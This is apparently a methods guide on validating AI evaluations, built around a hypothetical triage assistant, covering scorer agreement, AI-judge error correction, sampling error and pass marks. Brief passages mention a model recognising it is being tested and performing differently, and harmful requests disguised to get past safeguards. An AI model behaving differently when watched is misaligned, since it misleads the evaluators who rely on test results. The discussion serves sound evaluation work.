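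Testing with matched items requires no special access to the model. Suppose the triage company rewrites each of its 500 cases in the style of real patients' messages, and doctors confirm that the medical facts are the same. The assistant fails 4 cases in both versions, 5 only in the original and 20 only in the realistic one, so its failure rate is 1.8% on the originals and 4.8% on the realistic messages. If style made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about four times in 1,000.

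This comparison can't show whether the assistant recognised the originals as a test or handles untidy writing less well. Either way, the 4.8% rate counts against a claim about real patients, so matched items are the best starting point for a provider with limited access and money. They are less conclusive when the two rates agree. The assistant might handle both styles equally well, or it might have recognised both versions as a test, and only a comparison with results from actual use can rule out the second explanation.

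## Checking the scoring by human raters and AI judges

Doctors could read all 500 of the triage assistant's replies and decide which ones count as advice to wait. If the company wants to rerun the test after every change to the assistant, it will probably use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Scoring errors by either the doctors or the AI judge can change the verdict even when the assistant's behaviour stays the same.

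### What the Standards ask of scorers

The reporting rules in Standard 1.9 cover the people who score the replies as well as the doctors who review the cases. If the argument for the test relies on how scorers reach their marks, Standard 1.12 also requires the company to have evidence about that process. For example, a doctor marking triage advice should ignore how friendly it sounds, just as a teacher marking an essay for content should ignore the handwriting.

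Standard 2.7 requires separate figures for variation between scorers and variation between tasks. The company measures variation between scorers by having several doctors score the same replies, and variation between tasks by having the same doctors score replies to a new set of cases. Two doctors might agree on every reply and still count 9 failures in one set of 500 cases and 16 in the next.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation study that followed most of this advice. It covers VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six licensed clinicians trained on a scoring form with 30 specific items. Three of them independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, without knowing which chatbot they were rating. The team checked agreement after every 30 conversations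 in case the clinicians' standards had drifted. Overall agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The whole team is affiliated with Spring Health, whose staff developed the test, so an outside replication would be valuable.

### How to validate an AI judge

The company can validate an AI judge in a similar way, ideally before it knows whether the assistant has passed.

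1. Write a rubric that settles the doubtful cases, such as a reply that recommends both rest and a doctor. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), an AI grader that checked specific criteria produced scores that correlated 0.54 with physicians' scores. The correlation for an AI judge without the criteria was 0.26.
2. Have at least two doctors label a sample of replies independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements by a procedure chosen in advance. Keep the original labels.
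3. Calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures that it flags) and its specificity (the share of acceptable replies that it passes). *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows why one overall figure is not enough. Physicians had marked 77% of the scoring criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have agreed with them 77% of the time.
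4. Run the judge several times on the same replies. Stable verdicts are necessary, but they can be consistently wrong. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models score 996 school science answers three times each. Every model's scores were very stable, yet at the same pass mark DeepSeek accepted 71% of the correct answers and Qianwen only 50%.
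5. Test for irrelevant influences. The company could add a friendly paragraph with no medical content to each reply and see whether any verdicts change. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that AI judges gave longer answers higher scores. They also favoured answers from their own model or model family, even after the analysis allowed for length. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) therefore reports a model's rank under a second grader if the first comes from the same developer.
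6. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and repeat the validation if any of them changes.

### Why agreement can mislead when failures are rare

Suppose that the assistant's true failure rate is 1%, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Over 10,000 replies, the expected results are:

| | Advice to wait | Acceptable advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
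| Judge flags the reply | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Judge passes the reply | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge flags about 2.9% of the replies as failures, so the assistant appears to exceed the 2% limit although its true failure rate is 1%. About 69% of the flags (198 of 288) are wrong because acceptable replies outnumber failures 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on acceptable replies produces many false flags.

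Raw agreement hides this problem. The judge is right about 97.9% of the replies, which sounds excellent, but a useless judge that passed everything would be right about 99%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula, where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

To find *P*ₑ, the company multiplies the two scorers' rates for each verdict and adds the results. Here *P*ₑ is 0.01 × 0.0288 + 0.99 × 0.9712, or about 0.962, so kappa is about 0.46. The useless judge's kappa is 0, so comparing kappas is fairer than comparing the raw agreement rates of 97.9% and 99%.

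Kappa depends on how common failures are in the labelled sample. If half of the replies were failures, the same judge would get a kappa of 0.88. A company could therefore raise its kappa by adding obvious failures to the sample, without improving the judge. Kappa also combines missed failures and false alarms in one number, although their consequences are very different.

Raw agreement can be high when kappa is low in real safety tests. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI judge with two experts on 100 counselling dialogues. Raw agreement was between 78% and 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The paper overstates this result as strong alignment, because such values are only "fair" on the scale it cites. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found cases of high raw agreement with chance-corrected agreement near or below zero. The company should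 report sensitivity and specificity alongside any agreement figure.

### Correcting the failure rate

If the company knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the flagged rate. The flags consist of real failures that the judge catches and acceptable replies that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

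true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the triage example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 1%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. With the same flagged rate and sensitivity, a difference of one percentage point changes the verdict:

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate | Verdict at the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −0.1% | None, because the rate is impossible |
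| 0.98 | 1.0% | Pass |
| 0.99 | 2.1% | Fail |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 moves the corrected rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

Few validation samples are large enough to measure specificity this precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its judge was right about 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so one more mistake would have lowered the specificity by about one percentage point. The triage company would need labels for about 750 acceptable replies, more than the whole test contains, to measure a specificity of 0.98 to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

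*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the test. It also shows how to divide the labels between good and bad answers to narrow the interval. When failures are rare, most of the labels should go to good answers.

For a single run of 500 cases, it would be simpler for doctors to score everything, but they could also check every reply that the judge flags (about 14 in this example) and a random sample of the rest. Checking the flags removes false alarms from the count. The random sample is needed because a judge can miss nearly everything, and no formula can estimate how many failures it missed if it flagged nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which human reviewers confirmed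 23 defects.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the test as on the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of labels for several models depends on this assumption. The assumption may fail if version 5 of the assistant writes longer or vaguer replies than version 4. When Bentley and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, its agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the gap is a good reason to label a new sample for each major version.

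### How AI judges perform on safety tests

Even a small change to a judge's instructions can change a safety score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 harmful requests in a benchmark called HarmBench. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the same answers with 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The table gives the lowest and highest share of answers that it classed as harmful:

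| Model tested | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from superficial wording, such as "senior AI safety evaluator" or "seasoned content safety specialist". The prompt also affected the rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 with one prompt (5.8% against 7.9%) and less safe with another (16.8% against 15.0%), although DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2 stayed at the two ends of the ranking. If a regulator had set a limit of 5%, GPT-4.1 would have exceeded it with four of the 12 prompts, so a provider that could choose the prompt after seeing the results could often determine whether its model passed.

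Zhang also tried three judge models, and the rankings agreed less than with one. GLM-5 classed 14.2% of answers as harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Zhang ran GLM-5 only with the prompts that had made Sonnet stricter, so the difference may not be due to the model. Without human labels, Zhang can't say which prompt was most accurate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave to harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past the models' safeguards. Four safety judges from earlier research did only slightly better than chance against these labels. The finding is narrow because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. It still shows that a judge validated on ordinary answers may fail on unusual ones, which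 are common when testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

An assessor should not accept agreement among AI judges as a substitute for human labels. On some requests, several judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that a single judge slightly outperformed a panel of models at evaluating chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis.

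The judges in the VERA-MH study did much better. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and repeated runs of each judge gave nearly the same ratings. But the four judges matched only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians had placed in the most harmful category. A provider that reported only the 0.81 would omit the errors that matter most for safety.

### When experts disagree

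Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on the right label or have a rule for settling disagreements. Medical experts often disagree, and whether more labels would help depends on why they disagree.

Some disagreement between scorers comes from mistakes. For example, a doctor may overlook the last sentence of a reply and will correct the label on a second reading. Training, clearer forms and extra scorers reduce this kind of disagreement.

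Raters also disagree when they lack information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their labels, so replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

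To help the scorers agree, the triage company can give them a separate note with the patient's age, history and final diagnosis. It shouldn't make the patients' messages to the assistant clearer for this purpose, since real messages are often vague.

Experts can also disagree because they have different ideas of what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicidal thoughts than on replies about attention deficit disorder.

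Raters agreed least on whether the AI kept to proper boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied their standards consistently. The average of their marks reflects neither standard, and an AI judge trained to match it would measure something nobody had defined.

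Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. The VERA-MH study suggests that they depend partly on how specific the rubric is. On its form, a failure to mention being an AI counts as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm, which answers the question that divided the psychiatrists. A specific rule can make scorers agree even if it is wrong, so the people who write it need to give their reasons.

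The triage company can find out which kind of disagreement it has by returning the disputed replies to the doctors without their earlier labels and asking them to explain their verdicts. Doctors who change their minds probably made a mistake the first time. If they stand by opposite verdicts on "rest for now, but go to hospital if it gets worse", and give coherent reasons, the company has not yet defined "advice to wait". It must choose a definition before the final run, add it to the written claim and explain the choice. If the choice changes whether the assistant passes, as it would if six of the passes were replies of this kind, the company should report the failure rate under both definitions, so that a hospital with a stricter view can see that the assistant would not have passed.

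## Measuring error and setting the pass mark

Suppose the doctors have agreed on what counts as advice to wait, and the assistant's nine failures in 500 cases stand. If the company repeated the test, it would probably get a different number, perhaps 6 or 13. Before comparing the 1.8% failure rate with its 2% limit, the company needs to know how much that rate could vary between tests, which depends on how the test is repeated.

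### What counts as a repetition

Standard 2.0 requires evidence of reliability for each intended use of a score. Under Standards 2.1 and 2.2, the tester must state the range of repetitions over which the score should hold, justify that range, and collect evidence that matches it. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn that testers often choose a statistic without thinking about what counts as a repetition, and so define it by accident. They add that no single definition suits every test, because the right one depends on how people will use the scores.

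The triage company can work out what counts as a repetition from its written claim. The claim is about version 4 with its release instructions and settings, so those stay the same in every repetition. It also covers a year of complaints from many different patients, so the cases and their wording must vary. The assistant's wording is partly random, so each repetition needs a new run. The claim doesn't specify a scorer, so the result should hold with any qualified doctor or validated AI judge. If the company rents the underlying model, the date matters too, because the model's developer might change something during the year.

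Running the same 500 messages again would show only how much the assistant's answers and the scoring vary. The guidance in NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The triage claim requires generalised accuracy. The margin of error for generalised accuracy is larger because it allows for the choice of questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

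### Where the variation comes from

Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source. The company could estimate these in a pilot with several wordings of each case, several runs of each wording and several judges. The table uses invented components, in squared percentage points, for an assistant with a failure rate of about 2%. Both designs use 500 messages, with one answer per message and one judge.

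| Source of variation | Component | Divide by | 100 cases in 5 wordings | 500 separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | 100 | Number of cases | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Wording of each case | 60 | Number of messages | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Randomness in the answer | 40 | Number of answers | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Choice of judge | 0.25 | Number of judges | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | | | 1.45 | 0.65 |
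| Standard error | | | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |

The first three components are large because they describe single answers, each of which either fails or doesn't. The judge component is small because it describes how far a strict or lenient judge shifts the whole failure rate. The standard error, which is the square root of the total variance, is the typical distance between one measured failure rate and the average over all possible repetitions.

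The table shows where extra effort would help. Running each message ten times would reduce the 0.08 to 0.008 and change nothing else. Writing ten times as many cases would reduce every figure except the judge's 0.25, which would then account for most of the remaining error. A full analysis would also include interactions, such as a judge being strict only about vague replies.

How much extra runs or extra questions reduce error depends on the task. In NIST's example, a group of LLMs averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table set, the models' answers to the same question varied less between runs, but their results varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce error more on the fallacy test, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table test.

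In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used 350,000 judgements by AI judges to measure the error that remains however many questions a test has. If a single judge marks every answer, its bias towards particular systems stays in the scores. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, this limited the reliability coefficient to 0.80 when the judge was drawn from six current models, and to 0.60 when the pool also included three others, one of them deliberately weak.

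Anand also found that repeating requests can give a false measure of consistency. The service that passed requests to the judges had stored its earlier responses, and at first it returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. The triage company should check that its repeated runs produce new responses.

### Why a coefficient says little about one system

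Test makers often summarise reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which they can calculate from a single sitting of a test. For a test with *k* items:

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

The variances in this formula are differences between test takers. With only one assistant there are no such differences, so alpha is undefined.

Testing more assistants would produce a reliability coefficient, but its size would depend on which assistants took part. Suppose random error adds a variance of 4 to the number of failures. In a mixed group of assistants whose long-run failure counts have a variance of 36, reliability is 36/40, or 0.90. In a group of close competitors with a variance of 1, it is 1/5, or 0.20. The test is typically wrong by about two failures in both groups. Anand saw this effect in a comparison of only ten leading models, where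 differences between systems accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of questions.

As Lee and Harris explain, alpha also leaves out error from differences between testing occasions, so it will usually overstate reliability if the scores are supposed to hold over time.

For a decision about one system, the standard error is more useful, along with decision consistency, the probability that two repetitions give the same verdict. Standard 2.14 calls for standard errors near the pass mark, and Standard 2.16 for an estimate of how often two repetitions would classify a test taker in the same way. If a system has probability *P* of passing each time:

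decision consistency = *P*² + (1 − *P*)²

The chance that two independent runs of a test give the same verdict is lowest, at 50%, when the system is as likely to pass as to fail. A system that scores far from the pass mark gets consistent verdicts even if its score varies a lot.

### How many failures the company can allow

In 2024, developers still rarely reported error bars for question-and-answer benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged them to start, and gave the usual formula for the standard error of a pass/fail score, where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of independent items:

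standard error = √(*p* (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For nine failures in 500, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so it runs from 0.6% to 3.0%. The 2% limit is well inside that interval.

The formula works poorly when failures are very rare. If the assistant had no failures in 500 cases, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as though the test had proved that the assistant never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that error bars of this kind are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. An exact calculation is safer even for a test of this size, because at a 2% failure rate 500 cases contain only about ten failures.

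The exact method starts from the assumption that the assistant is not good enough and asks how surprising the result would then be. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) frames certification in the same way, as a test of whether the true failure rate exceeds a set limit, and extends the method to imperfect AI judges. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of at most *k* failures in *n* independent cases is:

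P(at most *k* failures) = sum over *i* from 0 to *k* of [*n*! / (*i*! (*n* − *i*)!)] × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

With *n* = 500 and *p* = 0.02, an assistant exactly at the limit would have at most four failures 2.8% of the time and at most five failures 6.5% of the time. If the company wants no more than a 5% chance of passing such an assistant, it can allow at most four failures. The nine failures it counted support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3.1%. The test therefore hasn't shown that the rate is less than 2%, as the company claimed in writing, though that might still be true.

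A strict pass mark has a price. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, would have four or fewer failures only 44% of the time. Two fresh tests would then agree with probability 0.44² + 0.56², or about 51%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. More cases help a great deal:

| Independent cases | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance that two tests agree at 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1.5% |
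|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 44% | 51% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | 67% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% | 96% | 48% |

With 2,000 cases, the company can be fairly sure of passing an assistant that fails half as often as the limit allows. An assistant with a 1.5% failure rate would still fail the test about half the time. Improving an assistant that close to the limit might be better than adding more cases.

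If the assistant fails none of *n* test cases, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is close to 3/*n*, or 0.6% for 500 cases. Even with a perfect record, a claim that the rate is below 2% needs at least 149 independent cases. The company has only 50 cases about children, so a perfect score on those would support only a claim of "below 5.8%". If parents are going to use the assistant and hospitals want the 2% limit to hold for children too, the test needs many more child cases.

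### Cases that share a source

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that doctors wrote 100 cases and produced five wordings of each. An assistant that fails to recognise a stroke in one wording is more likely to miss it in the other four. In the table of variance components, the choice of cases accounts for 100 of the 200 units of variation between single answers, so answers to two wordings of the same case have a correlation of 0.5.

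Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. For *m* wordings per case and a correlation of *ρ*:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here the effective number of cases is 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 167. With 167 independent cases, even zero failures would support only a failure rate below 1.8%, and a single failure would raise that bound to about 2.8%. The company could therefore allow no failures. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 19% of the time. The effective number is an approximation, and a detailed model of how failures cluster can give a tighter bound. Under the beta-binomial model, a common choice, zero failures would support a rate below 1.3%, but the company would have to show that the model fits.

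Measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between versions of the same school mathematics problem with different names and numbers, using a small model trained for mathematics. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the 100 test problems came from 100 different templates, but 9.2 when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the clustering, contained the true score only about half the time. For programming tasks from the same software project, the correlation was about 0.04.

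Miller had found a similar problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

The triage company can't use any of these correlations, because nobody knows how strongly its assistant's results on different wordings of the same medical case are correlated. It needs a pilot to estimate this. Qiu shows that a test with very few sources contains too little information about how sources differ to provide such an estimate, and that data from outside the test can fill the gap. Wordings are still worth testing, because real patients express themselves in many ways. But if the company can send only 500 messages, it learns more about the overall failure rate from 500 cases in one wording each than from 100 cases in five wordings each.

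### How much results move in practice

Safety results for LLMs can change from one run to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed, a number that controls the model's random choices. An AI judge classed each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one class. At temperature zero, which should make a model give the same response each time, 5% to 12% of requests still received more than one class, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Most requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

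Larger models may be steadier than these four, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Changes in individual verdicts partly cancel out in the total, so the overall score need not move by 20 points when 20% of verdicts change. At that rate, though, the company shouldn't describe any single case as "handled correctly" after one run.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature during testing to get steadier results, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose that, at its release temperature, the assistant gives patients dangerous advice in 30% of runs of one test case. At temperature zero, it might give its usual safe answer every time, and the test would record no failure. Repeating each case at the release temperature is a better way to get steadier results, but the benefit is limited. In Miller's worked example, with questions spread evenly from easy to hard, asking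 each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Wording affects absolute scores more than rankings. In *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how original models are when they invent alien creatures, rewording the prompt changed the models' scores but partly preserved their order. The paper therefore recommends that everyone use exactly the same prompt, which is sensible for comparing models. The triage company can also fix its own instructions, but it can't control what patients type, so it has to sample their wording.

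Varying one feature at a time can miss problems. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave a personality questionnaire to several models in 2,500 settings, covering every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five ways of labelling the choices and two orders of the choices. GPT-3.5's answers were stable in most settings. But 77 settings (3%) gave clearly different results, and nearly all of them combined numbered choices in descending order with Arabic or Chinese. An experimenter who changed only the language, or only the order, might have missed them.

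The best current models still give inconsistent answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

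Some drop is inevitable under the stricter rule. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would get all four variants right on all four tries only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that the mistakes are concentrated in particular questions. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the exam doesn't predict how often a text-based triage assistant will fail. It does show that a single-try score and a consistency score measure different things, and a provider has to decide which one its claim requires. The triage claim is about the proportion of complaints that receive bad advice, so it requires the single-try rate, whereas a claim that the assistant "reliably recognises strokes" would require the consistency score.

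Pass/fail verdicts can be more stable than the scores behind them. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of work on websites, repeated 15 combinations of task and model three times each. The scores varied almost twice as much as the team's preset target, but none of the 15 verdicts changed. With only 15 combinations, however, the true share of unstable verdicts could still be as high as 18%. The repeats also used the same tasks, and new tasks would probably have produced more variation.

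Many researchers don't report enough for readers to judge the error in their results. Anand's audit of 628 papers found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported uncertainty in some form, depending on how Anand coded the papers. That is higher than the 16% of benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review, though the two reviews counted different things. *evalci* (2026) provides free software for most of the methods Miller recommended, so they are no longer hard to use.

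### Justifying the limit

The 2% limit used so far is an assumption, and no statistical method can show that it is acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) describes the choice of an acceptance threshold as the part of performance evaluation that most obviously mixes technical and value judgements. The limit is the highest failure rate people will accept in use. The pass mark is the number of failures allowed on the test, and it has to be stricter than the limit if the company wants to be confident that the true rate is acceptable.

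One way to set a limit is to ask experts. The psychologist William Angoff described the best-known method in 1971. Judges imagine a candidate who is only just good enough, estimate the probability that this candidate would answer each item correctly, and add up the estimates. For the triage test, doctors would imagine an assistant that is barely fit for use without a nurse, and estimate how often it would wrongly advise waiting in each case. If they estimate 1% for each of 450 clear cases and 7% for each of 50 vague ones, they expect 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 failures in 500 cases, or a limit of 1.6%.

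The method makes experts look at the actual cases. However, few doctors can intuitively distinguish a 1% from a 2% chance of error on one message, and doubling every estimate doubles the limit. The company should therefore collect the estimates independently, show the doctors some real error rates from telephone nurses, let them revise their estimates, and publish the spread of the estimates as well as the average.

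A risk-based limit starts from the harm instead. Suppose that 20,000 people with urgent complaints will use the assistant in a year, that one in ten of those told to wait will be seriously harmed by the delay, and that the hospitals will tolerate at most 20 such cases. The limit is then:

20 / (20,000 × 0.1) = 1%

Under the company's 2% limit, the expected number would be 40. Every input can be disputed, but the calculation focuses the debate on a number of patients rather than a percentage.

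The right pass mark can depend on safeguards outside the AI system. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a system that writes malicious code. If ordinary security software would stop the code before it did any damage, the ability to write it matters less. The system therefore meets the example's threshold only if its code spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. The 10% is a working assumption, so a real assessor would have to justify it.

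The third approach compares the system with a reference. For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues take the two best-scoring systems among those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and use the worse of their scores as the reference. This guarantees that at least two such systems earn a grade of "Good" or better. The standard should rise as small models improve. The same automatic evaluator scores both the system and the reference, so some of its errors cancel out. But a reference is based on what is currently achievable, which may not be safe enough.

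For triage, the natural reference is the service that the assistant would replace. Suppose that telephone nurses answer the same 500 messages and wrongly advise waiting in eight of them, while the assistant does so in nine. If the two sets of failures are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 percentage points in the assistant's favour to 1.8 against it, so the company couldn't claim that the assistant is as safe as the nurses, even though the results look almost identical. It would have to decide beforehand how much worse the assistant could acceptably be, and then use enough cases to rule out a larger gap.

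The three approaches can check one another. If doctors arrive at 1.6%, the harm calculation gives 1% and the nurses miss about 1.6%, a limit of 2% needs a justification beyond being a round number.

### False passes, false fails and the timing of the choice

A false pass puts patients at risk, while a false fail delays a useful product and costs the provider money. The next table compares the company's original pass mark, under which any measured rate below 2% passes, with the stricter one. The comparison assumes 500 independent cases and perfect scoring.

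| True failure rate | Chance of passing with at most 9 failures | Chance of passing with at most 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Over 99% | 89% |
| 1% | 97% | 44% |
| 1.5% | 78% | 13% |
| 2% | 46% | 3% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 7% | 0.1% |

The original mark seldom fails a good assistant, but about a fifth of the time it passes one that misses the limit by half a percentage point. The stricter mark almost never does that, but it fails most assistants that are only moderately better than required. The right mark depends on the decision it supports. The Standards call for more precision when a decision has serious consequences, and accept less when the decision is easy to reverse or other evidence will check it. The company could reasonably use the original mark to decide whether to start a pilot in which nurses check every reply. The stricter mark is easier to defend for release without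 a nurse, which is the use the company claims, and the company can reduce false fails by paying for more cases.

These probabilities apply to one attempt. If the company can test up to five fresh sets of 500 cases, stopping when it gets a pass, an assistant with a true rate of 2.5% has about a two in three chance of meeting the original mark. An assessor therefore needs to see every run, including the failed ones.

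Choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores does similar damage. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, a task counts as passed if its score reaches 85% and no part of it is very poor. Under that rule, 31.7% of all runs passed, compared with only 7.4% at a cutoff of 95%. Moving the cutoff between 75% and 90% hardly changed the ranking of the systems, so the exact choice matters little for finding the best agent, but it could decide whether a provider meets a required pass rate.

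The AI Act's requirement to define thresholds in advance guards against this only if the company fixes beforehand everything that affects the verdict, including the limit, the confidence level, the number of cases, the treatment of repeated wordings, and the rule for subgroups such as children. If a company sets a 2% limit but decides after the test whether to compare it with the measured rate or with the upper bound, it can choose between a rule under which nine failures are acceptable and one under which five are too many. If it later finds a good reason to change the pass mark, it should report the result under both marks and test the assistant against the new one with fresh cases.

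## Checking that the score measures one thing and compares across languages and models

Suppose the triage company improves its assistant, tests version 5 on 500 fresh cases and counts four failures. That is few enough to meet the stricter pass mark. Sorted by condition, the results look like this:

| Urgent condition | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe breathing trouble | 108 | 0 | 0% |
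| Serious infection | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| Head injury | 70 | 4 | 5.7% |
| All others | 232 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |

The assistant passes overall, but it tells about one in 18 people with an urgent head injury to wait. If failures were spread randomly across cases, all four would involve head injuries only about once in 2,800 tests, so the company should look for a cause before it releases this version.

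### Totals and subscores

Standard 1.13 requires testers to provide evidence about how the items relate to one another if their interpretation depends on those relations. A claim about a failure rate depends on them very little. The triage total can work like the Apgar score for newborn babies, which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) mention in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. That score adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. A claim that the assistant is "cautious" does depend on how the items relate, because an assistant that is careful about infections should then usually be careful about head injuries too.

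Under Standard 1.14, anyone who reports subscores should show that they are distinct and reliable, and anyone who combines scores into a composite should explain why. Few of the subscores in the table are reliable enough to support a claim. With no failures in 90 infection cases, the company can claim only that the failure rate is below about 3.3%, and only the "all others" row has enough cases to support a rate below 2% by itself. Standard 1.15 applies the same caution to single items, so the company should warn hospitals not to treat one correct answer about a stroke as proof that the assistant recognises strokes.

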